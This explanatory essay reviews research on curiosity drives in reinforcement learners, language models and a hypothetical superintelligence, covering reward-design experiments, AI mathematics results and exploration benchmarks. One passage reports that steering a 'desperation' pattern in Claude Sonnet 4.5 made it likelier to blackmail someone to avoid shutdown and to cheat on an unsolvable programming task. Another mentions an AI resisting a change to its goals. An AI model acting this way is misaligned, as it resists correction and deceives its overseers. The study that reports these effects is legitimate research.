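Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the reward that a designer should give to a learner with limited abilities. They separated two scores that engineers usually treat as one. Fitness measures how well an agent's life went by the designer's standards, and reward is what the agent itself learns to pursue. The best reward *r*\* is whichever one leads to the highest average fitness:

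$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

*A(r)* is an agent that learns from reward *r*, *E* is an environment drawn at random, *h* is the history of the agent's life there, and *F(h)* is the fitness of that life. The researchers searched the candidate rewards by brute force, simulating many lives with each one and averaging the fitness.

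In one of their worlds, food lay in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Only eating raised an agent's fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward included a penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it didn't eat enough.

Another world contained two boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life, and after that every closed box held food. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 for a step in which it opened a box and −0.05 for any other step. Agents with this reward played with the boxes while they were still empty, so they already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for food had to learn this afterwards. Some other rewards led to even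 more playing, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

The biggest effect came in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird hunted for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at one of the other two ends. The bird could see a worm only when it was on top of it, and it couldn't remember where it had already looked. Its model of the world therefore kept predicting food at places where it had eaten before. With a reward for eating and nothing else, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a novelty bonus:

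$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately gives a reward of 0, and repeating it after twenty steps gives 0.95. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and ate about 409 worms. A designer who wanted the bird to eat as much as possible would therefore have done well to reward it mostly for something other than eating.

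### Does the advantage last?

The novelty bonus made up for the bird's lack of memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also tested a bird that kept track of where it had looked and planned accordingly. With no reward for novelty, this bird ate a worm about every nine steps in runs of 200,000 steps. The forgetful bird with the best reward ate one about every thirteen steps.

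They then varied how far ahead the bird could plan. This time it could always see the worm and was never more than eight steps from eating it. If the bird couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward. If it could plan eight or more steps ahead, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. At the depths in between, a novelty bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues suspect that, in general, an altered reward helps most when an agent has middling abilities and stops helping as the agent's limits disappear. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels similarly argued that an animal that fully understood the world would leave more descendants if it simply wanted descendants than if it wanted food and sex.

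This seems to count against a drive in a superintelligence, but having no limits in a small grid is very different from having none in the real world. Eight steps are enough to catch a worm, while a plan to cure ageing might take millions, with results nobody can predict. A superintelligence could therefore still be in the middling range on the problems it cared about most.

An agent that couldn't plan far ahead would still have remedies other than a drive to explore. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) explains that designers of planning agents usually deal with short foresight by scoring the situations where the search stops. The chess program Stockfish does this. Better scores improve an agent's guesses about how to reach its goal without changing the goal. An agent in a maze that could list the corridors it had visited also wouldn't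 need to find unvisited ones rewarding.

A limited agent sometimes needs an aversion to what it doesn't understand more than it needs curiosity. In another of the 2010 experiments, the bird's world had a dark room in the middle, and the bird couldn't tell which part of the room it was in. When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a heavy penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions were poor and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bird then learned its way around and took the long route past the room, and its meals rose from about 14 per 1,000 steps to about 90, close to the best possible.

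Bratman, Singh and colleagues note that these earlier experiments also ignore the work of finding a good reward. Testing 54,000 rewards over many simulated lives is easy in a small grid, and evolution did something similar for animals over hundreds of millions of years. But an agent that needs a well-chosen drive because it is short of computing power can't search for one this way itself, so the search has to happen beforehand, in evolution or in training.

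### A drive for early training

Byrnes, who compared curiosity in an AI to a chess program protecting its queen, thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning. He considers it plausible that developers could switch the drive off without making the system less capable once the system is intelligent enough to reason about its own thinking. He has sometimes read an extremely boring book because he expected it to help with something he badly wanted to do, even though curiosity was pulling him towards almost anything else. A mature AI could seek information for the same reason.

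Byrnes wants to remove the drive to explore because it could compete with better motives. If an AI finds him in a burning house, he doesn't want it to be torn between rescuing him and learning how people behave when they are on fire. He doesn't think an AI without the drive would keep overlooking something useful, such as a fire hose. He argues that if people can see that an AI isn't updating its decisions enough, a sufficiently smart and self-aware AI can also see this and correct for it.

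A game like *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates the two stages. A learner that starts with no knowledge and has never scored a point can't reason that a key will open a door, while an experienced player can, and so doesn't need a bonus for touching keys. But the drive becomes unnecessary only once the system has acquired some other way of deciding when to explore.

An agent with limited time and computing power could learn how to explore by practicing on many tasks, much as Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to try different levers without a novelty bonus. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of pairs of levers and scores it on its total winnings from each pair, including the early pulls. Training then strengthens any habit that raises the total, such as trying both levers at first and settling on the better one. Eventually the agent can explore a new pair sensibly without further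 training.

Lidayan and colleagues use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed to illustrate what the best possible learner of this kind would do. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a nearby bush has something better. Getting there takes energy and delays the next meal, so an ideal learner goes to look only if it gives enough weight to future meals. Otherwise it stays on the weed and may never find out whether the bush had better food. Even perfect exploration can leave an agent ignorant of the best option, because an ideal learner explores only when it expects to gain by it.

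They also describe a bonus that can help during training without changing which behaviour is best in the end:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The function *φ* scores how much the agent has learned from its history *h*, and *γ* is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and a discovery raises *φ* from 0 to 1. The agent immediately receives a bonus of 0.9. On every later step *φ* stays at 1, and the agent loses 0.1. Discounted by *γ*, those losses are worth 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to exactly 0.9 and cancel the initial bonus. The bonus therefore encourages a novice early on, but over a long enough life it gives no strategy an advantage over another. In a test with two levers and ten pulls, a bonus of this form helped a network learn the best way to explore.

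The proof shows that a designer can use such a bonus to encourage exploration without making it part of the official goal. It concerns only which behaviour earns the most reward, so it doesn't show what goals a network trained with the bonus will develop.

### Machines that share what they learn

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern doubts that machines need a curiosity drive, even when they are young. On this view, curiosity is worthwhile only under certain conditions. The world has to contain things that evolution couldn't have prepared an animal for, but it can't be so unpredictable that learning is useless. The animal has to remember what it learns. It also has to be able to act on that knowledge, which is why plants aren't curious. And it has to live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old.

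A kitten meets these conditions, and it needs at least half a year of pouncing and falling over before it can hunt well. It has to play because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and adjust to its new body within seconds or minutes. If that wasn't enough, it could learn from recordings of everything all other robot cats had done.

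When agents share what they learn, exploration can be worthwhile for the group even if it wouldn't be for any member alone. In the earlier lever example, an agent that saw a one-in-ten chance that the unknown lever was good needed at least 14 pulls to make trying it worthwhile. Fourteen robots with one pull each can also make it worthwhile if one of them goes first and tells the others the result. A large fleet should therefore test more unlikely ideas than a robot working alone would, although most of its robots never have to explore.

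Gwern mentions other substitutes. Machines can practise in simulations, and simple random variation in their behaviour often works surprisingly well. They can also learn from the enormous record people have left of their experiments and mistakes, which probably includes hundreds of thousands of years of video.

The most interesting substitute is posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole plans. It works like this:

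1. List the ways the world might be, and give each a probability.
2. Draw one of them at random, so that the likelier ones come up more often.
3. Work out the best plan on the assumption that it is true.
4. Follow the plan to the end, revise the probabilities in light of what happened, and draw again.

If the unknown lever has an even chance of being good, half the time the agent draws the world in which it is good, and pulls it. Otherwise it pulls the safe lever and draws again next round. The chance that it still hasn't tried the unknown lever after five rounds is 1 in 32. If the lever turns out to be worthless, the agent never draws the good world again. It never calculates what a pull would teach it, and it gets no bonus for learning.

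Following the plan to the end matters when a reward is far away. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of twenty doors, with a prize behind the last one. If it tosses a coin at each door to decide whether to go on or turn back, it will reach the prize about once in a million attempts. If it uses posterior sampling and thinks there is a 10% chance of a prize behind the last door, it will go all the way about once in ten attempts.

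If an agent has many copies, each can pick a different hypothesis about the world at random and act as though it were certainly true. Gwern compares such copies to "zealous closed-minded fanatics" whose successes and failures the others learn from. The copies together explore thoroughly, even though none of them has anything like curiosity.

Gwern calls this method optimal for a population, but that isn't quite right for the levers. If 1,000 copies choose at the same moment, about 500 will try the unknown lever, when one would have been enough. An agent with only one pull left will also try the unknown lever half the time, though it is then too late to use the answer. The method does better when there are many possibilities to test and the copies spread out among them. But someone or something has to list the possible worlds first, and the method fails completely if the true one isn't on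 the list.

Human data has a similar limit, because it doesn't include the results of experiments that no one has tried. People also produced much of it because they were curious, so a machine that learns from it partly depends on their curiosity. A superintelligence working beyond the edge of human knowledge would meet all of Gwern's conditions, since it would face unfamiliar things, remember them, use them and perhaps last for a very long time. Exploring would certainly be useful to it. But Gwern's point about learned exploration still applies, because an agent that explores whenever it helps can look curious to a naive observer without valuing information for its own sake.

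### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

All these methods assume that the agent can tell, at least roughly, when it is making progress. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley questioned that assumption with experiments on simulated robots in mazes, published in full in 2011 as *Abandoning Objectives*. An evolutionary algorithm bred small neural networks to steer the robots. The ordinary version bred from the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other version, which they called novelty search, ignored the exit and bred from robots that finished far from where earlier robots had.

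In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, breeding robots for closeness to the exit produced one that reached it in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for reaching new places, succeeded in 39. The maze had dead ends very near the exit, so selecting for closeness favored robots that were stuck behind a wall. A robot on the right path had to move away from the exit first. Novelty search didn't reward robots for staying in the dead ends, and because the maze was closed, they eventually ran out of new places to go other than the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search almost always failed because there was endless new ground outside.

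The experiment shows that a search for novelty can beat a search guided by a misleading measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about agents that can think. A robot that could draw a map would notice the wall and conclude that being close to the exit didn't mean it was on the right path. The robots in the experiment weren't curious either, since it was the breeding program that selected for novelty. The researchers also still used the exit to decide when a run had succeeded.

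Some researchers think invention in general is more like the maze than the levers. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, distinguish a complex world from an open-ended one, in which wholly new kinds of things can appear. They think humans cope with an open-ended world partly through curiosity, and partly by proposing explanations and then taking the actions most likely to distinguish between them. Scientists use this second method to design experiments, and an agent could use it in pursuit of any goal.

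In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things the observer couldn't have predicted, and if the observer can learn to predict them better by studying what came before. As in Schmidhuber's theory, random noise and endless repetition both fail the test. But countless new and learnable things interest nobody, such as the shapes of particular pebbles, so a useful inventor also needs some sense of what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest that models trained on human data could supply it.

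That suggestion weakens the case for a drive, because judging what is interesting doesn't require being interested. A talent scout who dislikes pop music may still be very good at picking hits. A machine could likewise learn which questions have interested mathematicians, and which of those led to results, and use that knowledge to choose questions for some purpose of its own.

### AI discoveries as evidence

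AI systems made many discoveries in mathematics in 2025 and 2026. In most cases people chose the questions and increasingly let the AI choose the methods.

In 2025, a group of mathematicians tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. In the summer of 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the ten came from a set of problems OpenAI had given the model, and the company had tried other major problems without success.

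In October OpenAI did the same thing on a much larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company posed. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt told the model to expect to solve the problem even if it was officially open. With so little instruction, the model must usually have found its own way to a proof, but OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results, so the other prompts may have contained hints.

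The AI company Anthropic has described one attempt in more detail. In 2026 a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He left the mathematical choices to Claude, which tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros are where the hypothesis puts them. The best previous result was 41.6%.

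This result is somewhat like the buried treasure that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, because nobody had asked for it. But the share of zeros in the right place is a well-known partial version of the problem Claude had been working on, so someone who cared only about the hypothesis would have had good reason to look there.

The staff member mostly contributed encouragement, with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. AlphaEvolve also did better with some encouragement, for reasons its users don't understand. Human researchers often persist because they are curious. A timer that sent "keep going" every hour might have worked about as well as the staff member, so persistence may be one of the easier benefits of curiosity to replace.

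People had more influence on the method when Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

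These results are strong evidence that great discoveries don't require choosing problems out of curiosity. A system can work on somebody else's question, abandon hundreds of failed ideas, and find a proof that people had failed to find for more than 150 years. The results are much weaker evidence about what goes on inside the system. Neither company explained in its announcement how it trained its model. The training might have included exploration bonuses, and a model might have developed something like a drive even without them.

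Mathematics also suits a machine that works on assigned problems unusually well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In biology or history, an investigator may need to notice that something is odd long before anyone can say what a correct answer would look like.

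It is less clear how much these systems have invented. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof seemed to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians are still working out whether it contains either. One of OpenAI's October results, a weaker form of the hypothesis, included a new technical tool, but its paper describes the main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Claude's August result also combined earlier lines of research. Much of human mathematics also consists of combining known methods in new ways.

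All these systems relied on people to decide what was worth asking. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians kept it famous, at least partly because they found it fascinating. A superintelligence with its own goals wouldn't need anyone to assign it problems, because it would keep running into them as it pursued those goals. But it might be slower to ask questions with no visible use. Riemann also worked out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about sixty years before Albert Einstein needed it to describe gravity. A machine that sought knowledge only for its usefulness could have developed that geometry early only if it treated pure mathematics the way Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it would treat odd patches of ground.

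## Do today's language models show curiosity?

Today's language models talk about being curious, and the best now explore unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people do. It is much less clear whether they want to find things out. A study might show that a model talks as if it were curious, asks questions, explores well when exploring helps with its task, or has a motive to learn that competes with the task. A competing motive would most resemble the drive in the monkeys that gave up water for information they couldn't use, but most research has looked at the other three.

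### Talking about curiosity and asking questions

A language model can say it is curious without asking any questions. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, told a small model, Llama 3 8B, that it was a "CURIOUS agent", and then made 70 remarks that invite a question. The model didn't ask a question about any of them. When told that football matches in Brazil usually come with unique social rituals, for example, it replied that it was "intrigued by the vibrant cultural practices" and described the chanting.

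The researchers then trained a small add-on to the same model, using questions people had posted on Reddit. This version asked questions 75% of the time. In response to the remark about football, it asked about popular traditions in Brazilian football. When they instead retrained the whole model on a slightly different mix of questions, it asked questions only 20% of the time, and it often said it was interested in a subject without asking anything.

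Asking questions also improved the models' answers. On a test of common sense about customs in different countries, accuracy rose from 48% to 56% when the trained version asked questions before the original model answered each test item. But the original model also answered the trained version's questions, so it received no outside information. The questions probably helped by making it think about the case for longer.

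The same paper compares questions written by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models' questions were more open-ended, less ambiguous, and varied less from country to country. The models were also poor at ranking topics by how much people in each country cared about them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, the best model scored 0.17 and GPT-4o scored −0.29. The researchers had told each model to imagine it came from a particular country, so the results measure how well models imitate human curiosity, not whether they have interests of their own.

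In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied the questions models ask in ordinary conversations. They used three large collections of chats between people and models, plus a fourth in which people had written the assistant's replies. GPT-5 mini sorted the questions, and human checkers agreed with it 92% of the time about which were curious. A question counted as curious if it explored a gap in understanding, a cause, an alternative, an assumption, another person's viewpoint or a hypothetical case. Questions such as "Would you like me to continue?" and "What format should I use?" didn't count.

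The models asked users about 232,000 genuine questions in the three collections with real model replies, and about 60,000 of these (roughly a quarter) were curious. The shares in the paper are lower because they also count questions inside stories, quizzes and templates. Curious questions were most common when users were discussing research, arguing a point or studying. GPT-4 and the Claude models asked a larger share of them than some small open models did, but people used the models for different things, so this isn't a fair ranking. The models in these chats are also now old.

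Many of these questions are like those a teacher asks. A model that asks "What assumptions are you making?" may help the user think, but it usually has no use for the answer. The researchers were mainly interested in the effect on users, whose next messages after a curious question tended to be longer and contain more exploratory questions. But when they followed some conversations for five turns, users who had been asked a curious question were slightly less curious than others for the first three turns. In a separate study, 50 people judged 230 sets of possible replies. They usually preferred a direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the reply that would make them want to continue.

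Borah and colleagues say they measured curiosity as expressed in conversation and don't attribute any inner state to the models. They also warn developers against using curious questions just to keep people talking. A company that wants longer chats could easily train a model to do this, and the model would seem more curious as it got better at prolonging them.

### Agents that ignore what they find

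Researchers can see whether a model investigates something unexpected when it works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions to the tasks where agents were likely to come across them. In two sets of tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's folder. In the third, it was a command listed in the help pages. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A, and recorded how often each agent saw the solution and how often it opened or used it.

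| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| Fixing software bugs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | over 90% | under 7% |

In 97.5% of runs in the simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b read a help page stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task". It used the command in 0.5% of runs.

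When gpt-oss-120b saw a solution in the command-line tasks, it used it in 18% of runs with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. A tool for editing files made agents better at fixing bugs but less likely to look at the solution, perhaps because they went straight to editing. A model trained narrowly on app tasks solved more of them at the first attempt than a model trained on a wider range of tasks (44% compared with 35%), but it used the planted solution less often. When each model had ten attempts, the more broadly trained one solved slightly more.

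Some agents may have ignored the solutions because using them looked like cheating. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since instructions to explore first also raised scores on the ordinary tasks, which included no solutions.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", meaning the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant things. A curiosity drive might have led the agents to investigate. Even a rough estimate of the value of information would have done the same, because reading the file took one command and could have completed the task. The agents therefore resembled neither a curious animal nor the calculating investigator that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

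### Games without instructions

Early tests on lever problems were also discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described such problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each lever's results. Otherwise the models often settled on a lever early and never returned to the best one.

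Models have since improved enormously. The clearest evidence comes from a set of puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few buttons, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the buttons do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to try things and work out the rules. For each level, the score is

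$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt, and *a* is the number the machine needed. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Scores can go slightly above 100% on a single level, and later levels count for more.

In a 2025 preview, the winning program scored 12.58% on a small set of hidden games. The program, a fairly simple network, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and searched among those. When the foundation released the full set in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. It translated some of the puzzles into algebra.

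ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It reduced each game to a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. By late November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100%, again with its reasoning preserved. Without preserved reasoning, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

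The software that preserved Astra's reasoning let it build on conclusions it had already reached, but didn't tell it what to try. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, nevertheless credits the software for the gap between the two setups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect of preserving reasoning in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, that model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. Rentschler and Roberts's lever-pulling model likewise fell to random play when they shortened its memory.

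Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the improvement. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On a separate, private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

Even allowing for this, the best models now explore very well, though this may not be curiosity. The instructions published with the games give the model the goal of winning, so it has a reason to investigate everything that might matter. The human testers also had a practical reason to investigate, since they got $5 for each game they solved. The scoring also penalizes every action, so a player who stayed on a level to find out what an unneeded button did would score lower than one who left as soon as possible. The games therefore reward the kind of exploration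 that an agent would do if it valued knowledge only for its use.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a player's choice of goal as depending partly on "intrinsic drive". Astra's scores support Soares's claim that a machine pursuing a goal set by someone else can do much of what curious people do, but they don't show that Astra has an intrinsic drive.

### Sampling or curiosity?

Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and their co-authors think that calling present agents curious is a mistake. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed while it works. Developers can make it produce more varied answers by adding randomness, by generating many attempts and keeping the best, or by searching through a tree of possible lines of reasoning. On their view, all these methods draw different samples from the same model, and none of them improves its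 picture of the world. Amayuelas and colleagues propose that people should call an agent curious only if it meets certain commitments:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its context, which is the text the model can take in at one time.
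5. In open-ended work, it decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody else has chosen. The fifth applies to agents that have to find their own questions.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. One kind of agent thinks up various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its notes. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment it would learn most from. Suppose two hypotheses imply that the material conducts electricity, but only one implies that it turns brittle in the cold. Testing the conductivity wouldn't help to choose between them, so the second agent would cool a sample. It would then revise its hypotheses and use them to pick the next experiment.

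Some systems already work roughly like this. In AutoDiscovery, which Amayuelas and colleagues describe, a language model states how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The system then favours lines of inquiry that change those beliefs the most, though people still supply the data. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a similar approach to the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which an agent uses a model of each game to choose what to try next. The paper reports that this greatly improved the performance of a fairly weak language model.

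Ordinary language models learn while they work. Everything an agent observes becomes part of its context, and its predictions usually improve as a result. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning can meet the first two commitments. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and that it disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

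The point that what an agent learns disappears has become weaker. Astra carried notes from one move to the next, and agents now routinely summarise long histories so they can keep working. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that what an agent learns could be stored in a memory outside its weights, so an agent with good notes seems to meet the fourth commitment at least in part. They are right that notes can only help through a limited context, but this only limits how much the agent can learn, and people's learning is limited too.

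The disagreement is then about why the agent chooses its actions. Amayuelas and colleagues answer two more objections related to this question. The first is that agents with tools interact with the world all the time. They reply that interacting isn't the same as learning, and cite the planted solutions that Engländer and colleagues' agents ignored. The second is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. They reply that the change came too early, because earlier training may have made the agent better at its job but can't revise its beliefs about what it just saw.

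The reply about tools was stronger before the latest results. An agent that works out the rules of an unknown game in fewer moves than most people must be learning from what it observes, and is very likely choosing informative moves. But Astra's informative moves also helped it win. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a test of whether an agent seeks information beyond what helps with its task. A researcher would offer the agent several actions about equally useful for the task, and see whether it preferred the one that would teach it most. The researcher would then remove whatever internal signal seemed to reward learning, and check whether the preference went away. They say that if nobody can inspect a model's internals, as with most commercial models, we should conclude that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated.

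The third commitment of Amayuelas and colleagues is also somewhat ambiguous. The agent with the new material might be running the most informative experiments because its owner wants a better battery. If that counts as curiosity, so does a superintelligence's pursuit of knowledge purely for its usefulness, and Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that a superintelligence would be curious. Amayuelas and colleagues mostly seem to require more than this, because they exclude agents whose choices depend entirely on the reward for the task.

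### Agents with nothing to do

An agent without a task can't be exploring to complete one. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a lasting memory and no task, for 18 runs in all. Some agents set up projects and worked through them. Others investigated their own thinking or wrote about what kind of thing they were. Some models did the same sort of thing in every run.

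Choosing a project without being asked looks a little like the fifth commitment. But companies train these models to be useful, and a model that receives no task may treat finding one as its task. The models were also trained on a great deal of fiction and philosophy about machines that wonder what they are. Because the agents had nothing else to do, the experiment couldn't show whether they would give anything up to learn.

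In 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had few or no instructions. The copies usually began discussing the nature of consciousness, and then often moved on to expressions of gratitude, spiritual language and near silence. A curious system would presumably have changed the subject to learn something new.

### Curiosity as part of a character

Models may also sound curious because their developers want them to. Anthropic has trained Claude for character since 2024. The constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, lists curiosity, calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage among the traits the company hopes Claude has. When Claude calls a question fascinating, it is doing something close to what Anthropic intended, so the remark is poor evidence that Claude would have become curious without such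 training.

Just as a person who sets out to become more patient may actually become so, a model trained to sound curious may also come to act that way. After Borah, Jin and Mihalcea gave it a small add-on, a model that had only said it was intrigued usually asked a question.

Research on the inside of models gives a better idea of how a trait might affect behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers found many patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions and become active in situations where a person might feel them. Artificially strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. The model also tended to prefer activities that activated patterns for positive emotions.

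Changing these patterns changed what the model did, so they affect more than its prose. Soares suggested that an AI might have something like an emotion that isn't connected to its choices, but that doesn't fit this model very well, at least for desperation. The experiments don't show whether the model felt anything, or that it finds learning rewarding. A concept of curiosity learned from human writing could help a model write about curious people, or play one, without making it seek information it didn't need for its task.

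A more direct test could copy the experiments on monkeys and mice. An agent would have to give up part of its score to learn something it could never use, and researchers would vary how much it had to give up. They would also have to make sure it wasn't just imitating a curious assistant. One way might be to run the test in the middle of long, dull work with no reminders of the model's assistant character, and see whether it still gave up points for the information.

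Even from a clear result, we could infer only a little about a superintelligence. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of writing by curious people, and are then trained further by companies that want pleasant and useful assistants. A superintelligence trained similarly might start out with similar habits, though it might not keep them. One trained mainly by trial and error on hard problems might have quite different habits. The weaknesses of today's models are an even poorer guide, since scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. The games do show that training can produce very good explorers whose exploration, as far as anyone can tell from outside, is fully explained by the goal of winning.

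## Would a superintelligence acquire a curiosity drive, and would it keep one?

A superintelligence without a curiosity drive would probably have little reason to give itself one, but training might give it one anyway. Whether it then kept or replaced the drive would depend on whether it valued knowledge for its own sake or only for its uses. The philosopher Nick Land and some of his readers instead expect competition to favour minds that want to think for the sake of thinking.

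### Would an agent choose to become curious?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that took no delight in discovery would not need to give itself that delight. Knowledge often turns out to be useful in unforeseen ways, but an AI could investigate odd things as a matter of policy, without missing anything. They say the opposite view assumes that a mind must either love discovery or never investigate anything.

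Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hearing how much people enjoy being curious would not tempt the AI to become curious. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. This AI is offered the chance to rebuild itself as a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that it would then be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that its future self would spend on its happiness some resources that could have gone into cubes, so it turns the offer down.

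A human would do the same if the offer were reversed. Suppose a pill would make someone care only about titanium cubes. After taking it, she would sincerely beg people not to change her back, but hardly anyone would see that as a reason to take the pill.

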